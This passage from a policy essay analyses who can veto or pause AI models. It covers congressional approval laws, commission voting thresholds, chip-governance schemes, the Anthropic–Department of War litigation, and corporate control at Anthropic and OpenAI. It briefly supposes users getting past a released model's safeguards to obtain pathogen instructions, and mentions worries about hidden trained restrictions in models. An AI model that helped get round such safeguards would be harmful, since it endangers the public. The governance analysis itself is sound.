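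Resolutions that do go to the president have failed too. The Senate sustained Trump's vetoes of a resolution on Yemen in 2019 and another on Iran in 2020, as Lynn recounts in *Trump Says "I'm Gonna Be Vetoing a Lot of Things"*. The override votes were 53 to 45 and 49 to 44, each 13 votes short of two thirds.

An approval law restores much of the power that Congress lost in *Chadha*. If either chamber declines to approve a pause, the pause ends, and the president has no resolution to veto. The Court's objection does not apply, because Congress set the time limit in a statute passed through the ordinary legislative process.

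But the executive may evade the deadline. The War Powers Resolution also requires military action that Congress has not authorised to end within 60 days, with an exception for emergencies. When that deadline arrived on 1 May 2026, Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, despite continuing attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports. An AI agency might lift a pause for a day and then order another. An approval law would need a rule against repeating an order on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act has for its provisional orders.

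### Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain

Congress can also let an outside body block a federal decision while keeping the power to overrule that body by simple majority. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state refuse to host a nuclear waste repository after the federal government had chosen a site there. The refusal stood unless Congress passed a resolution approving the site within 90 days of continuous session. The act limited debate on the resolution, so senators could not filibuster it.

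President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the choice in April. The House passed a resolution to override the veto in May by 306 votes to 117. In July the Senate voted 60–39 to take up the resolution and then passed it by voice vote.

Simple majorities were enough partly because Bush wanted the site and signed the resolution. If a president had vetoed it, its supporters would have needed two thirds of each chamber. A statute can exempt an override resolution from the filibuster, but under *Chadha* the resolution must still go to the president to be signed or vetoed.

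An AI law could let a state block a model's release in the same way, unless Congress voted within 90 days to allow it. The release would be on hold during the dispute, and members of Congress would have to go on the record. One state could delay a national product but could not stop it permanently without allies in Congress. This design would suit a warning that merits further review better than one that requires secrecy, because Congress would have to debate the evidence.

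Yucca Mountain also shows that one override may achieve little. After Congress overrode Nevada's objection, the project still needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and new funding every year, and the lack of either could block it. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, Congress stopped funding the project, and the repository has never opened.

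### How many votes out of five should start a pause

A commission could order a pause without waiting for Congress, but it would need its own threshold. Assume that it has five members who judge each model independently. Each votes to pause a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. If a pause takes at least *k* votes, the probability of one is

P = Σ C(5, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 5.

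Here *p* is 0.7 or 0.2, and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of five. For a dangerous model and a threshold of four votes, the calculation is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 53%.

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 5% of the models the commission examines are dangerous, and missing one does *L* times as much harm as a needless pause, then the average harm per model, measured in needless pauses, is 0.05 × *L* × (share of dangerous models missed) + 0.95 × (share of safe models paused).

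| Votes needed | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused | Average cost if a miss costs 10 | Average cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67.2% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 26.3% | 0.26 | **0.40** |
| 3 | 83.7% | 5.8% | **0.14** | 0.87 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 0.24 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.03% | 0.42 | 4.16 |

The least harmful threshold is three votes if a missed danger does 10 times as much harm as a needless pause, and two votes if it does 100 times as much. When exactly three members vote to pause, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 24%. When only two do, it is about 3%. Pausing on two votes is therefore worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least 29 times as harmful as a needless pause. For one vote to be the best threshold, a missed danger would have to be about 275 times as harmful.

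On these numbers, requiring a supermajority of four does the least harm only if a missed danger is less than about three times as harmful as a needless pause. Few people who fear a catastrophe would accept that ratio. A better argument for a supermajority is that members may vote to pause too readily. If each member voted to pause 40% of safe models instead of 20%, requiring four votes would do the least harm when a missed danger is 10 times as harmful as a needless pause.

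The threshold for extending a pause can differ from the threshold for starting one. A two-week pause does much less harm than a six-month one, so it is reasonable to start it on weaker evidence. If a missed danger does 100 units of harm, a needless short pause does 1 and a needless long one does 10, the table supports two votes to start a pause and three to extend it. This assumes the chance of danger is still 5% when members vote again. In practice they would have learned more by then, which could justify either threshold.

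The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in the 1980s, in organisations that choose which projects to approve. In a "hierarchy", every manager who reviews a project must approve it, while in a "polyarchy" any one manager can approve it. Hierarchies reject more good projects than polyarchies do, but accept fewer bad ones. If any member of a five-member commission can pause an AI release, the commission is a hierarchy, because a model goes ahead only if all five accept it. If a pause requires all five votes, the commission is a polyarchy, because one member's acceptance is enough to let the model through.

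### What happens when members rely on the same evidence

The calculation overstates how accurate committees are, because real members rarely judge independently. If the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel were independent and had the error rates above, a majority vote would miss only about one dangerous model in a thousand. That rate is unrealistic, since the experts may all be reading the same tests from the same developer.

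A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the members judge independently in half of all cases, and that in the other half they rely on the same piece of evidence and vote as a bloc, so five members are no better than one. With a threshold of three, the five-member commission would then pause 76.8% of dangerous models instead of 83.7%, and 12.9% of safe ones instead of 5.8%.

If a missed danger counts as a loss of 10, the average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The average loss with one member deciding alone would be 0.34, so the shared evidence removes half the benefit of a commission. Adding members would not solve the problem. The 60-member panel would still miss about 15% of dangerous models, because nothing corrects the error when every member relies on the same mistaken evidence.

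The Fable 5 episode may have involved evidence of this kind. The calls other companies made to officials after Amazon's warning added a great deal if those companies had tested the model themselves, but little if they were repeating Amazon's findings. A commission could reduce the problem by having different teams test the model and by recording each member's vote before discussion begins. The commission would still be vulnerable if one president had appointed every member for their views on AI.

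### The unilateralist's curse

When each developer decides for itself, the implicit threshold for going ahead is one developer. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the step happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile. The most over-optimistic person may therefore decide for the whole group, even if all of them mean well.

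When five developers can each build the same dangerous model, it stays unbuilt only if all five hold back. If each independently recognises the danger with probability 0.7, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. A five-member commission that needs all five votes to pause has the same chance of pausing, so leaving the decision with each developer is like requiring unanimity to stop the technology. With ten such developers, the chance that all hold back falls below 3%.

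Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to the group's judgement as well as their own. A developer could follow that advice by withholding a model that most of its rivals consider too dangerous. But the developer may suspect that its rivals are trying to slow it down, which is a reason to have a neutral body collect the judgements.

The opposite problem arises if any one of five bodies can impose a pause. The most alarmed body would then decide, and with the same numbers, the five would halt two thirds of safe models. But because an agency can lift a needless pause and a developer cannot recall published weights, the curse is a stronger reason to require wide agreement before an irreversible release than before a short pause. That still does not justify letting any one body renew a pause indefinitely.

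### Voting rules for chips that several states control

Some proposals would apply these thresholds to governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a built-in, tamper-resistant processor that could enforce rules agreed between states, such as a requirement to take certain safety measures during a large training run. Chips with all the necessary features do not exist yet, and governments would have to agree on a design that none of them could secretly control.

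In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the major states or blocs are "approvers", and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. If a chip's owner has not installed a valid update by then, the chip locks down. If the approvers cannot all agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

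Tsebelis's result implies that if every state must sign a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone, and adding more states can only make new restrictions harder to agree. But when existing rules expire, a state that refuses to renew them pushes the chips towards a halt. The same signature can therefore allow a state to block new restrictions, and also to stop the chips when the old rules run out.

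How much stopping power it has depends on the number of signatures an extension needs. With five approvers, the earlier figures apply if each state judges as independently and as accurately as a member of the commission:

| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Refusals that stop the chips | Halt if development is dangerous | Halt if development is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.03% |
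| 3 | 3 | 83.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 67.2% |

However, states would not vote like independent experts. A government might refuse to sign to win a trade concession, or because it had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips and wanted to disable other countries' chips. If there are only three blocs and an extension needs two signatures, any two can threaten to shut down the third.

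Lowering the requirement to one signature removes the threat of a shutdown but creates an opportunity to cheat. If all the states agreed to a stricter update, one could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which version of the rules they are running. A government could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a hidden site.

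The main alternative is to pass new rules by *k* of *n* votes, so that no single state can protect a dangerous practice. A state could then block a rule alone only if it held at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is four if a rule needs seven of ten votes to pass. The others could outvote a state with fewer votes, perhaps on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to demand enough votes for a veto.

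Their model of whether states would keep such an agreement helps explain why. They set the value of staying in at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. They also assume that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The expected value for a state that breaks the agreement first is 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, where *w* is its chance of winning, so it gains by leaving only if *w* is above 74%. If the other states could impose rules that reduced the value of staying to 0.8, it would gain by leaving if *w* were above 59%. A veto protects a state against such rules and so gives it less reason to leave.

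The same veto may make the agreement less useful, because if one government can block every new restriction, the others may remain bound by rules that no longer control the danger. The model leaves out this risk, since its 10% chance of catastrophe applies only to a race outside the agreement. A veto is therefore easier to justify as a way to keep the main powers in the agreement than as a way to make the rules safer.

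Aarne and Petrie also consider a more radical argument, that each major state should be able to halt frontier development because the consequences could be global and perhaps existential. Development would then need the continuing consent of every major power. On the figures above, this rule would almost never let dangerous development continue, but it would also halt safe development about two thirds of the time. Halting safe development that often is acceptable only if the danger is very large or the halt does not affect most uses of AI.

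A veto could be safer if the starting rules were strict. After a major incident, states might ban all large computations and then add exceptions one at a time. Each state's veto would then protect the ban instead of blocking it, as in Tsebelis's account of how vetoes preserve a policy already in force. Aarne and Petrie warn that better algorithms could eventually make even computations below the size limit dangerous, so the states would still need a way to tighten the rules.

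Aarne and Petrie propose limiting the damage from a veto by separating the chips used for AI research from those that run existing models. A refusal to renew the rules would then stop new development but leave approved systems running, including those that hospitals or power grids depend on. A fallback set of rules on the chips would allow small computations whatever the governments decided. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be hard to build into early versions of the chips, and they doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research even with the fallback in place.

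## Whether a developer's refusal can block a required measure

An agency or Congress can decide on a pause, but the developer usually has to carry it out. Whether the developer's refusal can block the pause depends on what it refuses to do.

A developer that refuses to stop running a model defeats the pause unless someone else can switch the model off. Refusing to release or supply a model usually creates a pause, because outsiders can't use it, as when Anthropic halted general releases in November. Such a pause can be narrow, because the company may keep using the model internally and customers may turn to a rival's.

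A developer may also be willing to supply a model, but not on the government's terms. If neither side gives way, only the government goes without the model.

### Who is able to carry out the order

A developer has a legal right to refuse a measure when no law or valid order requires it to act. It has the practical power to block the measure when nobody else can carry it out. It can have either without the other, depending partly on where the model runs.

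| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centres | The developer, or a utility that cuts power to the whole site | The developer |
| Rented cloud computers | The developer or the cloud provider | The developer |
| A customer's own systems | The customer | The developer can train a new version, but the customer must install it |
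| Anywhere, from published weights | Each user, for that user's copy only | Each user, for that user's copy only |

Outsiders can often stop a model without the developer's help, but repairing one is harder. A cloud provider can filter requests, while retraining a closed model requires its weights, its training code and engineers who understand both.

In 2016, Apple had practical power to resist a federal magistrate judge's order to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write special software and sign it with a key that only Apple held. It refused, and the government dropped the case after an outside party found another way in.

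An order to repair an AI model therefore needs a fallback that outsiders can enforce. Officials can punish a developer for refusing to install a safeguard, but they can't produce the safeguard themselves. If the order also requires the model to go offline unless the safeguard is installed by Friday, a cloud provider can shut the model down.

### The Defense Department's demand

The fullest legal test of a developer's refusal concerns the terms on which it supplies its models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, always prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous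 warfare. The department accepted those terms, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible.

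On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two procurement statutes. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

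Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the statutes sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the other statute. She did not require the department to keep using Claude.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

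### Whether contract limits are a veto over military operations

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction.

The government also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Its lawyer, James Harlow, argued at a July hearing that the department can take apart a rifle to inspect it but not an AI model. Each new version might therefore contain a restriction Anthropic had not disclosed, Parloff reports.

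Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It had also proposed contract language disclaiming any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that a real saboteur would have promised whatever the department wanted rather than take a public stand.

The technical evidence favoured Anthropic on one point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once a Claude model is on the department's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts. It had a contractual right to limit how a deployed model was used but no practical way to enforce it.

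Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that the government then shifted its argument from interference with deployed models to restrictions hidden in future ones. The second worry is more plausible, since Anthropic trains those models and testing may not reveal everything. But it applies to every developer of closed models, including those that accepted the department's terms.

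Anthropic's position is only partly a veto. The company could prevent the department from using Claude for two purposes, but it could not prevent an operation that another company's model could support. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

The accusation would be stronger if a commander had to wait for a company's permission during an attack, as Michael's account of the December meeting implies, or if the department had no ready substitute. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was not easy. The department could reduce both problems by agreeing on exceptions in advance and keeping a second supplier.

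### What the courts decided and left open

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the injunction permanent. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes much of the difference between the rulings to the wording of the two statutes.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
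|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Whose conduct creates the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Bad intent required** | Yes | No |
| **Free speech** | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Fair procedure** | Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
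| **Milder measures** | The record did not show that Hegseth had considered any | Hegseth could reasonably conclude that none was available |
| **Result** | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The department may exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contract work |

The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

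Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the statute at hostile or deceptive acts, and so had not authorised the designation. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. National Law Review adds that the same reading could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

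Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about why the government acted. The majority stressed that the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations broke down, according to the opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin stressed that the department had also accepted the two restrictions for years. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

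The D.C. Circuit's account explains well why the department stopped using Claude. It does not explain why Trump barred agencies with no military role from using it, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Only Lin was asked to rule on those broader measures. The two courts still conflict, because Lin also found retaliation in the formal designation that Hegseth made on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

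Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous tasks could lose its defence business because of that training, even if its reasons were good. If the Commerce Department one day required a safeguard that the Defense Department disliked, the Defense Department could exclude a developer that complied.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending then, so both rulings stood.

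Neither court decided whether the government can force a company to supply a model, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The courts also did not decide whether a developer can keep a model running in defiance of a safety order. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, or on its claim to a property interest in its existing contracts.

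Nobody had ordered Anthropic to sell, so the courts were deciding how heavily the government may penalise a refusal. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Lin confirmed that the department may choose another supplier, so a developer's freedom to refuse does not include a right to keep the customer.

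### Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The government routinely uses the contracting power for ordinary military supplies, and in 2023 the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on large training runs. Forcing a developer to supply a model against its will would be a much bigger step.

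The government's case would be strongest if it wanted a model that the company already sells, on the company's usual terms, and weaker if it wanted that model without limits on its use. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions are such terms because its policy for the department always contained them. The government could reply that Anthropic had relaxed other terms for the department, so its terms were not fixed, and that Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway.

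A demand for altered safeguards would be even weaker, because the same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude model without its trained refusals would be a new product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement. A priority order also cannot stop the company's engineers from resigning.

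If the act didn't cover a demand, the president probably could not rely on his own authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that, without authority from Congress, President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a wartime strike.

A developer could also object that the order compelled it to speak. This objection is weak if the government demands an existing model, because supplying one resembles selling any other product. The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters equal access or lose federal funds. The Court treated that requirement mainly as a rule about conduct.

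The objection is stronger against forced retraining, because engineers would have to write code and shape the model's answers to suit the government. The developer could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Apple made a similar argument about the iPhone software, but the FBI's case ended before a court ruled on it.

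A developer that objected on property grounds would probably receive money but not block the order. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has applied this protection to trade secrets, which could include model weights. A fair price for a frontier model's weights would be difficult to determine, but a court could do so after the government had the model.

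Whoever can compel a developer to supply a model can block a safety pause. If a developer withheld a model because it could not make the model safe, an order to supply it would end the pause for at least one powerful customer. A statute could prevent this by requiring an independent finding that the model is safe enough for its intended use before anyone can compel the developer to supply it.

The speech objection could also protect a developer that refuses to add a safeguard, because an order to add one, like an order to remove one, dictates what engineers build. Regulators can largely avoid this problem by making the safeguard a condition of keeping the model in service. The developer can then comply by switching the model off, without writing any code.

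### Thirty months to withdraw Makena

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how a company with no right to block a safety decision can still delay one. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. That trial's results, published in 2019, showed no benefit.

- **5 October 2020:** The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval. The maker declined to withdraw the drug voluntarily and asked for a hearing.
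- **17–19 October 2022:** The FDA held the hearing, and its outside advisers voted 14–1 against keeping the drug on the market.
- **29 December 2022:** President Biden signed a law with a faster withdrawal procedure for drugs with accelerated approval.
- **March 2023:** The maker, by then Covis Pharma, agreed to withdraw Makena but wanted a wind-down period.
- **6 April 2023:** The FDA withdrew approval with immediate effect.

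The maker had a right to a hearing but no right to refuse. Because sales could continue until the FDA reached a final decision, requesting the hearing kept Makena on the market for most of those 30 months. The new law replaced the formal hearing with notice, a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and public comment. It also let the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, which reduces the risk of a long wait for evidence.

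The delay would matter more for a dangerous AI model. The main complaint against Makena was that it did not work, and the FDA did not treat it as an imminent hazard, a finding that would have allowed an immediate suspension. A model that helps people make weapons could do irreversible damage within weeks. An AI law that copied the old Makena procedure would let developers delay a required measure, even if they could not block it permanently.

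### When a developer withholds a safety update

Suppose testers find that users can get past a released model's safeguards and obtain instructions for making a pathogen. A regulator orders the developer to install a stronger filter within three days. The developer refuses because the filter would also block legitimate medical research.

Some people hold that a refusal should never block a safety order. Under that rule, a developer couldn't gain time by arguing, but the order would need a fallback, since officials may be unable to build the filter themselves. The rule also gives too little protection against a bad order. The filter might make the model much less useful without making it safer, and the developer may be the first to discover this.

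Others would protect a refusal to release as a private choice. This is reasonable for a whole model, because a company that keeps it off the market does not expose the public to it. But withholding a safety update leaves users with the dangerous version, so a developer should be free to do that only if it also takes the old version offline.

The protection also needs an exception for testing. If a company could refuse to show an unreleased model to evaluators, nobody outside the company could judge whether it should stop using the model internally. The company can give evaluators secure access without selling the model or publishing its weights.

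Under a third approach, a refusal would trigger fast independent review while the order stays in force. The developer would restrict the model or take it offline, and a judge or expert panel would rule on the order within, say, 14 days. In the meantime, the developer could propose another fix, such as limiting the model to vetted laboratories. This approach suits the dispute over the filter best because it would correct a bad order without leaving the public exposed, as prompt judicial review of an emergency stop would.

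Keeping the suspension order in force during the review is cheaper only if the regulator is right often enough. Suppose that running a dangerous version does $10 million of harm a day, and suspending any version costs its users and developer $2 million a day. If the regulator is right in three cases out of ten, leaving versions online during the review costs an average of $3 million a day, so suspension is cheaper by $1 million a day. If the regulator is right in only one case out of ten, leaving them online costs an average of $1 million a day, so suspension is more expensive by $1 million a day.

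On either assumption, choosing the wrong default costs an average of $14 million over a 14-day review. Over the 913 days that Makena's withdrawal took, it would cost $913 million. So people who disagree about how often regulators are right still share a reason to want a quick review.

### When a developer leaves the jurisdiction

A developer can also respond to an order by withdrawing its service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy practices. The withdrawal worked as a pause, but only for users in Italy.

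A developer can also defeat a measure that depends on continued supply by leaving the market. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. A country that requires an AI company to offer a safer model may end up with no model from that company. The withdrawal would protect residents from direct use of the dangerous version, but not from a cyberattack or pathogen that someone abroad develops with it.

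A company could also send a finished model's weights abroad in hours. Moving a large training run would take much longer, because the company would have to find enough specialised chips and electricity in the new country. A government that controls the supply of those chips may still be able to stop a developer that has left its territory.

A developer's refusal still cannot legally block an order after the developer leaves the country, but officials can enforce the order only against what stays behind, such as offices, bank accounts, customers and cloud contracts. Export controls on model weights could help if officials applied them before the move. The Commerce Department issued such controls for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind them.

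If the law protects a company's refusal to release a model as a private choice, it should also let the company leave a market. It need not let the company move a suspended model abroad and run it there. The government could also require a departing company to tell customers how to shut down or secure their copies. These instructions matter most when the model runs on customers' own systems, because the developer can no longer switch it off and may stop supplying repairs.

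Independent review is much less effective once a developer has left the country, because the company may ignore the result. A law could require large developers to keep a legal representative in the country and deposit money that they forfeit if they leave to avoid an order. Even a large deposit might not deter a company that expected to gain far more by winning the AI race. Stopping such a company would require the cooperation of the country it moved to.

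## How a company's veto differs from an elected official's

A chief executive who vetoes a model's release often keeps it from the public. An elected official's formal veto mainly blocks legislation, so when a governor or president vetoes a safety bill, the models it would have restricted can go ahead. Officials can also stop models, but they do it through agencies, as the administration did in June through the Commerce Department.

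| | Chief executive | Governor or president |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of authority** | The company's ownership of the model, and appointment by its board | Election, and powers that a constitution or statute grants |
| **Reach** | One company's models, at any stage and in any country | Every developer that a bill would cover |
| **Information** | Test results, logs and staff reports, often before anyone outside has them | What developers, agencies and outside experts report |
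| **Incentives** | Revenue, rivals, lawsuits and reputation | Votes, party, donors, economic growth and national security |
| **Duty to give reasons** | No general duty, though state laws and company policies require some disclosures | Must send written objections when returning a bill |
| **Override or removal** | The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Two thirds of both chambers can override; voters or impeachment can remove |

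The number of companies a decision covers matters most when a pause has to bind rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A governor who signs a bill can bind every large developer that does business in the state.

The US Constitution requires a president who returns a bill to send objections with it, and California's governor has a similar duty. This duty is weaker than it looks, because no court checks whether the objections are sound. Still, opponents can answer them in public, and the sponsor can write a new bill that meets them. An outsider who disagrees with a company's decision may never learn why the company made it, or even that it made one.

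### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision on each model. The board has authority over both, and the company's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing splits control of the board between a trust and the founders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, it would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with people who would. The trust also chooses its own new members, as Anthropic reported when Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined.

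The seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly control a company called Founder LLC. It holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share and that the majority decides. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. One of the seven is Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

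The founders also have some influence over the trust's side of the board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. If the board has seven seats, four is a bare majority, so that one seat could decide which side prevails. Fried thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company works. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them.

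Outside investors used to have more power over the trust. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Fried thought this usefully restrained the trustees, who would not push too far if they feared removal. Under the new structure, much more of that restraint comes from the founders.

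None of this gives the trust an express power to halt a release. NDTV Profit says the trust exercises its authority through the composition of the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names them but does not mention a power to stop a model. If the trust has to change the board first, it will probably be too slow for an emergency. The November pause did not test the trust's authority, because Amodei announced that pause himself.

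### OpenAI's express power to halt a release

OpenAI's documents give a nonprofit the power to halt a model's release. Since a restructuring in October 2025, this nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the for-profit company that builds the models. The foundation's board can appoint and remove the company's directors under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

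The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitments.

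The committee has used its authority at least twice. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, which appeared in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, he testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays. He also testified that the committee's requests for more data had held up other models and that the company had not pushed back.

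His testimony partly answers an objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two delays are evidence that the nonprofit can slow a release. But the public does not know which models they affected, how long they lasted or why the committee wanted them, so it cannot tell whether OpenAI lost much by them.

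OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 is better documented. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The delay shows that OpenAI can choose to hold back a model, but neither account mentions the committee, so it isn't evidence that the committee can force a delay.

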